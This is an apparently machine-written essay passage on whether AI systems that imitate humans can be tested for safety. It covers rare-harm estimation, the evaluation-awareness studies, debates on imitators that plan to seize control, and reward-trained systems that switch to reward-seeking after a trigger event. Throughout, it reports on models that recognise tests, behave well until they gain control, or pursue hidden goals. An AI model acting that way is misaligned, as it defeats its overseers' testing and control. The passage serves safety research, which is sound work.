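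How well the discriminator generalizes probably depends on the kind of harm. Suppose the reference human is a pharmacist who answers questions about doses. The discriminator needs only a rough model of how pharmacists behave to flag an answer that tells a patient to drink bleach. But suppose the imitator recommends 50 mg of a drug to a patient who should have 5 mg, and 50 mg is a normal dose for other patients. The answer has the usual length, tone and vocabulary, so to detect the error, the discriminator would need information about the drug and have to take the patient's details into account. A large language model trained as a discriminator might manage that, but a small classifier that had learned to detect machine-written prose probably would not.

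An obviously harmful output won't necessarily get a low score either. The classifier may rely on other clues and miss what a person would find obvious, as GPTZero's poor results with ELIZA showed.

Operators can test the screen without waiting for a real catastrophe by writing examples of catastrophic outputs and counting how many the discriminator rejects. If it rejects all of 29 independent examples, they can be 95% confident that it would reject at least 90% of outputs of that kind. Showing 99% takes about 300 examples, all rejected. A screen that stops 99% of catastrophes would reduce the number expected in ten million uses from ten to 0.1. This test requires far fewer examples than checking three million outputs, but they have to resemble the catastrophes that the imitator would really produce. For example, testing 300 answers about bleach wouldn't show whether the discriminator rejects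 answers that give the wrong dose.

Reading the rejected outputs is a poor way to check whether the imitator ever produces a catastrophic output. If the screen rejects 1% of ordinary outputs, it will reject about 100,000 in ten million, and at most about ten of those will be catastrophic. A reviewer would have to read about 10,000 harmless outputs for each catastrophic one.

### The reference human's own rate of harm

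The bound on the imitator's harm and the guarantee from ideal screening both include P_human(S), the probability that the human causes the harm. So far we have mostly treated it as zero, but people make mistakes, and an imitator can repeat a person's mistakes on a much larger scale.

Suppose the pharmacist answers 50 questions a day, 250 days a year, and gives a dangerous answer to one question in 100,000. That is one dangerous answer every eight years, which most employers would probably accept. A perfect imitator of the pharmacist would pass any test of indistinguishability, but it would give about 100 dangerous answers over ten million questions. Screening its answers with the discriminator wouldn't help, because the pharmacist is exactly as likely to give the same dangerous answers.

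The operators also cannot measure a rate this low directly. To show that the pharmacist's rate is below one in a million, they would need three million answers, none of them dangerous, which would take the pharmacist 240 years. They could collect the same number from 240 pharmacists in a year, but that would measure the group's average, and the pharmacist they chose to imitate could be worse. So they have to assume the pharmacist's rate is low, based on their character, training and past conduct.

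Ordinary conduct may be a poor guide to how someone behaves under extreme pressure. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a LessWrong post, proposes recording a household of people as they work at a computer, then running many fast imitations of them to try to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. In the comments, Wei Dai shared another commenter's concern that humans may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case their imitations would not be safe either. The discussion mentions circumstances that an ordinary worker would not face. For example, an imitation that manages others might develop ambitions to take over the world, or an imitation might panic if it realised its memories were invented.

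The proposer replied that if the system learns from well-adjusted people, "I don't think everyone ends up dead", however strange things become for them. The proposer would ask whether the real people, if called in to choose the action, would try to take over the world, and argued that people pursue their goals lazily and with common sense. The reply is plausible for a deliberate takeover, which takes sustained effort towards an end that few people want. It is less convincing for harm that takes only a moment of panic or bad judgment, since well-adjusted people are capable of both.

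If extreme situations come up as often in the test as in use, P_human(S) already includes the human's behavior in them. Suppose one situation in 100,000 is extreme, and the reference human does serious harm in one in 20 of those. The human then does serious harm in one in two million situations overall, or five times in ten million uses. A test with 100,000 situations would include about one extreme situation, so it would probably show nothing about how the human reacts.

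The imitator's reactions are just as hard to determine, because the distance between human and imitator is an average over situations. If emergencies make up one situation in 1,000, an imitator could behave completely unlike the human in every emergency and add only 0.001 to the distance. It could still pass a test that allows a distance of 0.01.

If the operators can recognise emergencies in advance, they could put the person and the imitator through simulated ones and test that behavior separately. If they limit the distance within emergencies to 0.01, the imitator's departures from the human there can add at most 0.01 × 0.001 to its overall rate of harm, or ten cases in a million outputs. The simulations would also show how the person behaves under pressure, provided the person takes them seriously. The next section covers the separate problem of situations that nobody thought to simulate.

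### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

The calculations so far assume that operators sample until a rare output appears. Importance sampling, which Taylor used to add up the probabilities of parse trees, is faster. Operators sample from an altered system that produces the harmful output more often. They correct for the alteration by weighting each output by p/q, where p is its probability under the original system and q is its probability under the altered one.

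Suppose an imitator produces a certain harmful output once in a million tries and an altered version produces it once in ten. Each occurrence gets a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. In 1,000 samples, the altered version produces about 100 occurrences, whose weights add up to about 0.001. Dividing that sum by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.000001, with a typical error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 100 million outputs to be as accurate.

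The estimate can be badly wrong if the harm can happen in several ways and the altered system produces only some of them. Suppose there are two equally likely ways, and the altered system produces the first often and the second almost never. The estimate will nearly always be half the true rate, and nothing in the sample will show that it is too low. On the rare occasions when the second does appear, its huge weight makes the estimate much too high. The method is correct on average only because these errors balance over a great many repetitions.

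Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating the probability of a rare output when the true probability was known. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. Each method estimated the probability that a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular target token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

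Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that searched for inputs leading to the target token. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, instead recorded the model's internal state on ordinary inputs and split each state into two parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the target token. The resulting estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

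Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and all three methods beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods that don't search for inputs, because a search can fail completely. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. If an imitator misbehaved only when given a secret password, it would be similarly hard to find the input that triggers the misbehavior.

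*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found a weakness in this comparison. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application. Without the adjustment, the two search methods often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because they had found no input that produced them. This error is especially dangerous in a safety test, since a failed search looks the same as a safe system. Quadratic logit decomposition never produced these zero estimates, but it tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

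Parulekar and Liu's own method is a form of splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. If each of six stages has a one-in-ten chance given the stage before, the final event has a one-in-a-million chance, but a sampler can estimate each stage's probability from a modest number of cases. They applied this to the model's internal states, with each stage bringing the target token closer to being the top choice. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it mostly overestimated. They suggest that an audit for catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

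These experiments varied the input, and each input had one fixed output. A language model in ordinary use also picks its words at random, so it may answer the same question safely thousands of times and then answer it harmfully. Angell and colleagues measured this with 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a deceptive email to get people's bank details. They gave each request to five models that had been trained to refuse, and an automated judge decided whether each answer was harmful.

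| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks its top word | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these harmful answers may be the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce at least one apparent harm for 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. An automated judge used to count very rare harms needs an extremely low false-alarm rate, or a person has to check the answers it flags.

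To estimate the rates with fewer samples, they built an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal state that pushed it towards harmful answers, then used importance sampling to correct for the change. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues found that small changes in a request's wording could greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate for one request about making someone feel inferior was about one in seven million. Among 25 rewordings of that request, none designed to trick the model, the highest estimate was about one in 700. The lower figure is uncertain, because the estimates were checked against 10,000 ordinary samples, too few to confirm so low a rate. Still, a low rate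 for one wording is little evidence of a low rate for others.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied even rarer events by retraining a copy of the model to produce the event of interest. The method can start without examples of the event, but it needs a signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data, the signal could be the probability that it issues a delete command. A second term in the training objective discourages the copy from concentrating on a few ways of producing the event, and the method strengthens this term when the weights become too uneven.

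They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion parameters. For the simplest kind of event, at probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, even counting the computation used for retraining. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within 1.2 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 16). This is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion, but not to certify a precise limit.

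By comparison, Yang and colleagues generated no cases of events rarer than about one in 100,000 when they tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which explores possible texts by making a series of local changes. They also caution that their own weights cannot prove that the copy has found every way the event can happen.

Importance sampling has some practical limits when applied to an imitation test. It needs the probabilities that the original and altered systems assign to their outputs. A developer has these for an imitator but not for a person, so the method cannot measure the human's own rate of harm. It also works by causing failures, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. A developer can keep harmful text on an isolated computer, but an agent altered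 to delete data has to be tested in a convincing imitation of the systems it would normally control.

### Forecasting from a small test to wide use

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at a larger scale than they had tested. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. A query with a one in 10,000 chance of producing a bad answer may never produce one in a test, so these probabilities contain information that a count of failures misses.

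Jones and colleagues found that if p is the highest elicitation probability to expect among n queries, −log p falls roughly as a power of n. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a p of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a p of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a p of about one in 60. Jones and colleagues fit this power law to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries.

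Jones and colleagues' main experiment concerned instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Another language model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each, and they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, including tests with only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries.

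Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers up to 500,000 queries once each. That chance could be high even when no single query was particularly risky. Operators of an imitator care about this chance, although for most harms they would want to count every harmful answer, not just one particular sentence. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled each query repeatedly and counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword, and their forecasts were still accurate.

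Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with a similar forecast, using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The predictions were close. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* instead trains agents so that a small set of tasks is enough to forecast their worst case.

All these forecasts depend on the riskiest test queries following the same pattern as the riskier ones that will come later. This is reasonable if a model gradually becomes more likely to misbehave as queries become more provocative, but not if an imitator is safe until it meets a particular trigger. The ten highest probabilities would then come from queries without the trigger, and the line through them would not predict what happens when the trigger appears. Jones and colleagues note that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that test and deployment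 queries come from the same source.

An operator who uses these methods still has to define the harm in advance. Wu and Hilton point out that the definition can include another model's output, such as whether GPT-4 answers yes when asked if a program contains bugs. For an imitation test, operators could define the event as an output that the discriminator rates as almost certainly machine-made. They could then estimate how often the imitator produces such outputs, read the ones they find, and add any harmful ones to the discriminator's training data. Operators could begin this search without a list of harms, but it would miss the pharmacist's wrong dose if the discriminator rated it as ordinary.

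## Whether behaviour in the test carries over to use

The limits on harm in the previous section assume that each kind of situation comes up as often in use as in the test. If it doesn't, the limits get looser. Let T be the total variation distance between the situations in the test and those in use. No event can differ in probability by more than T between the two. If the imitator responds to any given situation in the same way throughout, then

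rate of harm in use ≤ rate of harm in the test + T

Suppose the pharmacist's imitator has passed with an accuracy limit of 50.5%, which allows up to 10,000 harmful answers per million even if the pharmacist gives none. A new drug then goes on sale, and 2% of questions are about it, so T is now 0.02 and the limit on harmful answers rises to 30,000 per million. The test result is no evidence that the imitator will answer the new questions as carefully as the pharmacist would, though it may well do so. Anyone who trusts the imitator on the new drug is relying on an argument about how imitators behave in unfamiliar situations.

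### An imitator that learns to plan

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argued that an imitator might go wrong in such situations in an especially dangerous way. A flexible model that favors simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should come to approximate the process behind them, which involves planning. Training is unlikely to reproduce that process exactly, so the result may be a planner whose aims differ from the person's. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited time ahead, but the imitator learns to plan without that limit. An unlimited planner has reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down, because both help with almost any long-term aim.

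Suppose a manager never looks more than a year ahead, and every recorded decision is about a project that lasts a few months. A planner with a one-year limit and a planner with no limit might make the same choice in every recorded case. Neither a prediction loss nor a discriminator could then show which kind of planner the imitator had learned to be. The difference would appear only when the imitator had a chance to do something that pays off over decades, such as gaining lasting control of the company.

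Krueger was unsure how much this matters. He conceded that mistakes in imitating a person may be fairly harmless, and that developers could use only kinds of model that don't plan. He later said he was worried about superhuman planning, which he presumed would be simpler to describe than human planning.

Jessica Taylor, who appears to have written one of the replies (another commenter credits an idea in it to "Jessica"), wanted an argument for safety to start from indistinguishability relative to a stated class of discriminators and a stated distribution, which GANs provide fairly directly. The next step is that the person being imitated is corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction from the operators, and that the discriminator could tell if the imitator weren't. For example, if the person could take over the AI laboratory by force but never does so in the training data, a discriminator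 doesn't have to be very capable to judge that the person probably wouldn't do it in a new situation either.

She acknowledged that this needs a further argument that the discriminator generalizes well enough. She thought that argument seemed easy to make if the takeover involves something as obvious as weapons. For subtler plans, she wanted a discriminator that has access to the imitator's internal states and is at least as capable as the imitator. Detecting a bad plan, and detecting that the person wouldn't make it, should then be no harder than coming up with the plan. (As an earlier section explained, a discriminator with this access can always identify the machine, so a separate inspector would have to do this job.) She expected the remaining problems to be subtler than the one Krueger described.

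Krueger replied that he didn't think indistinguishable imitation with an idealized discriminator was realistic. It might become possible one day, but he didn't expect it by any particular date. He was asking what might go wrong if people built imitators in the coming decades.

Training cannot correct a takeover attempt that the imitator never had a chance to make. So even a discriminator that generalizes as well as Taylor hoped is useful only if it is running when that chance arises. Taylor's argument therefore supports screening every action during use more than it supports relying on a passed test.

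Another commenter pointed out that Christiano's later proposals called for imitating a small part of human behavior that training might capture exactly, and no longer for imitating people in general. Christiano was fairly optimistic that this could work on any distribution of questions if the system kept breaking them down until only very simple ones were left. An unfamiliar question would then become a set of familiar pieces, but the system could break it down badly because it is unfamiliar.

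### The case that a good imitator would not take over

Cohen and Hutter, whose paper appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, defend something close to Taylor's position. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person and easy to distinguish from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it will probably not do this. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who claims it would needs to show that each step leading to that outcome is plausible.

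Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's worry as the claim that "accomplish X" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator may settle on the first and pursue X by taking over the world. They reply that an imitator has to account for all its data. A theory that people act like people in most situations but like perfect optimizers in a few would be oddly cumbersome. The perfect-optimizer theory also couldn't fit the whole dataset, because nobody has ever acted that way. Even someone who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to tell from a planner that takes over the world just to ensure success. If a small change to a model would make it fit the data better, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that change.

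This reply is strong if the recordings include occasions when an unlimited planner would have acted differently from the person. Cohen and Hutter think nearly all human behaviour is evidence of this kind. In the manager example, however, the two planners agree on every recorded project, so training on those data doesn't favour either one. How often real data would fail to distinguish such planners is an empirical question that neither side's argument settles.

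Cohen and Hutter also discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that some part of a network has a goal of its own, imitates well in training so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its goal once it is in use. This bears directly on the test, because such a network would pass. They have two replies:

- The planning part has no reason to believe in a future in which it could act. Training selects it for one accurate prediction at a time, and it has never seen its choices affect anything outside the calculation.
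- It could not protect itself anyway. The network must contain a component that works out what a human would do, and in training the planning part does nothing except approve that component's answers. Cohen and Hutter remark that a rock could do that. Training would therefore tend to put the planning part to better use or replace it with something constant.

They concede that the second reply isn't conclusive. The first reply fits next-word prediction, where each prediction is scored without regard to its effect on later ones. It fits Ho and Ermon's adversarial method less well, because there the imitator learns from the effects of its actions on later steps.

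A critic of the main argument wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that nobody has data on what people would do if they suddenly acquired the power to dominate everyone else. Some might well use it, the critic argued, so an imitator that seized control might be imitating them accurately. The critic still thought imitation was probably safe, but only because it seemed unlikely to give a machine such power. A defender answered that very few people would want everyone dead, since nobody would be left to praise them, and that many imitators would exist at once and limit what any one of them could do.

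The critic's point seems right about seizing control but much weaker about extinction. It means that the operators have no human outputs to compare with the imitator's in the situation that matters most. The operators also test a frozen system. A commenter in another discussion argued that a machine able to do what adults do would have to keep updating its network as it worked, since people learn new things during a long project. If those updates come from something other than imitation, the system in use will gradually diverge from the one the operators tested.

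### A test with no limits on where it applies

A LessWrong post, *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, tries to close these gaps with a much stronger criterion. In its strong form of the Turing test, every human H has a machine counterpart m(H), and no detector can statistically distinguish the two by their outputs. The detector may be any combination of people and machines that uses up to 10^30 arithmetic operations in total. It compares many copies of H with many copies of m(H), each over about a year of life, starting in different states, such as sleepy, surprised or slightly drunk.

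The post then describes replacing the people who run the world with their machine counterparts one at a time, beginning with someone like the US president. If a replacement caused a detectable difference in how the world turned out, the rest of the world would have acted as a detector that distinguished the machine from the human, contrary to the assumption that the two are indistinguishable. So no replacement makes a detectable difference, and the world run by machines has the same distribution of outcomes as the world run by people. The post defines an AI as aligned if it achieves this. In a second version, the AI replaces the best possible human team of up to 10 billion people for any given purpose.

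One problem with the proof is that differences too small to detect at each step can still add up. If each of 8 billion replacements raised the probability of a world war by one in ten billion, together they could raise it by 80 percentage points. By the arithmetic used earlier for judgments, detecting one of those shifts would take about 8 × 10^20 runs of the world. The rest of the world is also too big to count as a permitted detector. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, a middling estimate, 8 billion people do about 2.5 × 10^32 in a year, or 250 times the permitted budget. The author concedes that a detector the size of the world is overkill and suggests that a smaller one around each person would probably work about as well, though the proof would be messier.

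The main objection in the comments, from a user whom another commenter identifies as jimrandomh, was that a machine smarter than people could work out that it was being tested, behave as the testers wanted, and do what it liked afterwards. The author answered that the machine would then have failed, because it had not acted as the human would. The reply, apparently also from jimrandomh, was that a test is "something you do before it matters". If someone passes a bank's test of trustworthiness for tellers, gets the job, then takes all the money within reach and runs, it would be strange to say that the thief had failed the test. And if the bank had also advertised on a private forum for brilliant con artists, the test would be nearly useless, since those applicants would all act like honest ones until it was too late.

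The author replied that the strong form is a "purely mathematical criterion", like a building's center of mass, and not something anyone carries out. A machine either meets it or doesn't. A commenter asked what use the criterion was, and whether it amounted to saying that aligned AI is aligned AI. The author said it didn't, since a human might also kill you if given the chance, and the machine only has to match that probability.

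The post is right that the criterion isn't quite circular, because its standard is human behavior and not good behavior. But the post's conclusion depends on including cases that no test can reach. Two machines could behave exactly as the person does until they gain control of something important, after which only one continues to do so. Only that machine meets the criterion, but every test the operators can run beforehand gives the same result for both. The theorem is about the machine that meets the criterion, and the operators don't know which one they have. They can't even run the comparison as the post describes it, because nobody can start a real person over and watch the same year many times.

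The author argued that training would produce the first machine because machine learning picks the smallest model that fits the data, and the smallest model that mimics a human has no room for exotic behavior. Krueger argued the opposite, that a superhuman planner may be simpler than a human one. Neither claim is strong evidence about what a trained network will do without a way to measure how simple each model is.

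### Models that recognize a test

The con artist's strategy works only if the machine can recognize a test, and language models often can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) describe this ability, called evaluation awareness, as common among the most advanced models and warn that it undermines test results if models behave differently in use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier cases, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could identify alignment tests from their transcripts and often identified their exact purpose.

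Larger models seem to be better at detecting evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability increased with model size according to a power law. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which cites a 2026 document from Anthropic, an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one advanced model because its outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested.

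The same study trained a simple classifier on the internal states of six models to distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones. For every model, the classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random evaluation prompt above a random ordinary one, was above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC works like the accuracy of a judge who sees two outputs side by side, so the earlier formula for pairs applies, and the distance T between the two sets of prompts must be at least 0.22. If T is 0.22, a system that caused no harm on the evaluation prompts could still cause harm on 22% of the ordinary ones.

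This is only an upper limit, and a classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses the difference. The two sets of prompts may differ in style for incidental reasons. A model's statements about being tested are more direct evidence that it has noticed, but the test result is misleading only if the model also acts on what it noticed.

These results are also not about pure imitators, because developers train current language models by reinforcement learning as well as by imitation. A system trained to earn rewards has an incentive to behave differently in tests, unlike one trained only to predict people. But a pure imitator can still learn this behavior from the human it imitates. People tend to be more careful when they know someone is watching. If the human outputs come partly from supervised sessions and partly from ordinary work, a faithful imitator will copy the difference, so its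 behavior will look better in a supervised test than elsewhere. The operators can avoid this by collecting human outputs from ordinary work and testing under the same conditions.

Testers can also measure how recognizable their test is. The software that accompanies *EvalDetectBench* does this for existing benchmarks. An operator with records of real use could train a discriminator on the situations instead of the answers, and rewrite the test until the discriminator can no longer tell test situations from real ones. This makes the test harder to recognize, but it doesn't help with events that haven't happened yet, such as the arrival of a new drug.

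The imitator cannot tell Christiano's audits from ordinary use, because the audited situations come from use itself. But occasional audits would probably miss an imitator that does all its damage in one action, like a bank teller who steals everything in a single transaction.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops the division between test and use. Its imitator never finishes training. Whenever it is unsure what the person it imitates would do, it may let that person choose the action. The paper gives the example of a sales representative who emails clients. No simulation could anticipate everything the clients will need, and a relationship that goes wrong can't be restarted, so the imitator has to be careful from the beginning.

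It works with a list of models of the person. Each model gives a probability to every possible action after any history of events, and each has a weight that says how plausible it is. At every step the imitator does the following:

1. Update the weights. For each action that the person chose, multiply each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that action, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Actions that the imitator chose itself don't count.
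2. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number set in advance.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. Take that action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, ask the person.

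The imitator takes action a on its own with probability min π(a), where the minimum is over the kept models π, and asks with probability θ = 1 − Σ min π(a).

Suppose four models of the pharmacist have weights of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The imitator keeps the first two. It drops the third because 0.04 is less than 0.05 × 0.99, and it drops the fourth too. (With α at 0.005, it would have kept all four.) It then receives two prescriptions, one routine and one for the new drug.

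| Prescription | Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | dispense it | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Routine | phone the doctor | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Routine | ask the pharmacist | – | – | 10% |
| New drug | dispense it | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| New drug | phone the doctor | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| New drug | ask the pharmacist | – | – | 95% |

The two models make nearly the same predictions about the routine prescription, so the imitator mostly acts alone. Their predictions differ for the new drug, so it nearly always asks, even though the model to which it assigns the highest probability would have dispensed the drug straight away.

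This addresses Krueger's worry. Suppose one of the kept models is a planner that would seize control at the first opportunity. That model can lower but never raise the probability of an action, so it can only make the imitator ask more often. If another kept model gives the seizure a probability of zero, the imitator won't attempt it. The post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents the result as a limit on what such hidden planners could accomplish, but doesn't claim that they will be easy to eliminate in practice.

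The protection depends on keeping the correct model of the person on the list. While that model is there, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take any given action on its own. If we also count the times it asks the person, the probability of any action at a given step is at most 1 + θ times the person's, where θ is the chance of asking. For something that takes ten steps, with a 1% chance of asking at each, the factor is at most 1.01^10, or about 1.1.

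If the correct model starts with weight w, the chance that the imitator ever drops it from the list is at most α/w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w to keep that chance small.

Over thousands of steps, factors of 1 + θ can multiply to a very large number, so a guarantee for a whole lifetime needs a further proof, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give. They show that if an event would be unlikely with the person acting the whole time, there is an upper limit on its probability with the imitator acting, even though the imitator starts out knowing nothing about the person. They also prove that the probability of asking shrinks towards zero. This second result matters because an imitator that always asked would trivially satisfy the first.

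They illustrate the method with a travel agency. An employee picks restaurants for three fussy clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the probability of a yes is one third, two thirds or 1, which makes 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the employee. A client quits once the recommendations clearly don't follow the right probabilities. With α set to 10^−14, the imitator asked the employee for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. A client needed a recommendation at about 12,300 of those steps, so the employee handled about 4% of the requests. If all the models started with equal weight, the chance of ever dropping the right one was at most about five in a billion.

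The theorems assume nothing about the surroundings, which may change in any way at any time, but they do assume that one of the models on the original list describes the person exactly. This is a mild requirement in theory, because the list can include every computer program that could describe a policy, with shorter programs given more weight. In practice, a program that describes a real person would be very long. If it took a million bits, its starting weight would be around 2^−1,000,000, and α would have to be smaller still. The rule in step 2 can keep up to 1/α models, more than any computer could store, and the imitator might keep asking for a very long time before it ruled out enough of them.

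Practical versions use a handful of neural networks instead. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say this approach works, and mention several experiments in which an imitator deferred to the demonstrator when it predicted that it would make an error or when an ensemble of imitators disagreed. All of those experiments used settings that restart after a failure. A handful of networks also lacks the guarantee. Networks that learned from the same recordings may all make the same mistake in an unfamiliar situation, and the imitator would then go ahead without deferring to the demonstrator.

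The person must also be available and able to answer. In an emergency that takes seconds, asking may be no better than doing nothing. Asking also doesn't make the person more reliable. A frightened or careless answer takes effect unchecked, and the imitator learns from it.

### Staying close to an imitator

When developers go on to train an imitator for reward, they usually keep the new system close to the imitator by adding a penalty based on its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imitator. Even if the imitator has passed a test of indistinguishability, a system kept close to it in this way may not be nearly as safe.

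Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this can fail. They begin with a case in which the person never takes a certain action, but the imitator takes it once in a thousand times because it can't completely rule the action out. By the measure that training controls, the imitator is very close to the person, with a divergence of about 0.001 nats. If the new system is an exact copy of the imitator, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite. The divergence is not symmetric, and the two steps measure it in different directions, so a system can be close to an imitator that is close to the person without being close to the person itself.

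Training for reward makes this problem worse because it can turn a small probability into a large one. If the imitator gives an action a probability of one in a million, a new system that takes the action with certainty adds log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, to its divergence from the imitator. Suppose the developer allows an average divergence of 0.01 nats per word over an output of 10,000 words, for a total of 100 nats. The system can write almost everything as the imitator would, take the bad action at the one step where it earns a large reward, and stay well within the limit.

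Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a possible model of the person and gives shorter programs more weight. For any model of the person, there is a second program that behaves identically until some event E first happens, and then pursues the reward as effectively as possible. The second program needs Δ more bits to describe the event, the reward and a few other details, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Until E happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between their weights. When E happens, the ideal imitator therefore still gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least a 2^−Δ share of its prediction. A system that switches entirely to that behaviour diverges from the ideal imitator by at most about Δ bits.

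The first day of 2031 is an event of this kind, and it takes very few bits to describe. If Δ is 100, the imitator on its own would switch to seeking reward about once in 10^30 times, so rarely that no test would find it. But the divergence for switching every time is only 100 bits, or 69 nats, which is within the allowance in the previous example.

More data hardly helps. As data accumulates, some events stop being unprecedented, so the simplest event that is still unprecedented becomes more complex. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

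The result is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's view that imitation is probably safe. A pure imitator draws its actions from its predictions, so it takes an action with a predicted probability of one in 10^30 only that often. The danger comes from a second system that searches those predictions for whatever earns the most reward. The theorem shows only that a policy with high reward and low divergence exists. Training would still have to find that policy, and the policy would have to be harmful. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues expect it to be harmful when the reward is an imperfect proxy for what people want.

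They acknowledge that current systems are too weak to fail in precisely this way. In an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained to predict text, they found that the model tended not to assign very low probability to simple behaviors. A system trained for reward, with a penalty for diverging from the model's predictions, exploited this. They call the outcome bad but not catastrophic.

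Limiting the total variation distance instead would be worse, even with a perfect imitator. If the limit is 0.01, a system can behave exactly like the person in 99% of runs and pursue its reward by any means in the other 1%.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose keeping the system close to the cautious imitator, which asks for help. They describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I *mightn't* do". If any plausible model of the person gives an action zero probability, the cautious imitator never takes that action on its own, so the system's penalty for taking it is infinite. The reward-seeking program from the theorem no longer helps the system, because it is one model among many and can only cause a request for help. This removes the problem in theory, but nobody has been able to test it, because the cautious imitator takes far too much computation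 to run and researchers don't yet have a good approximation.
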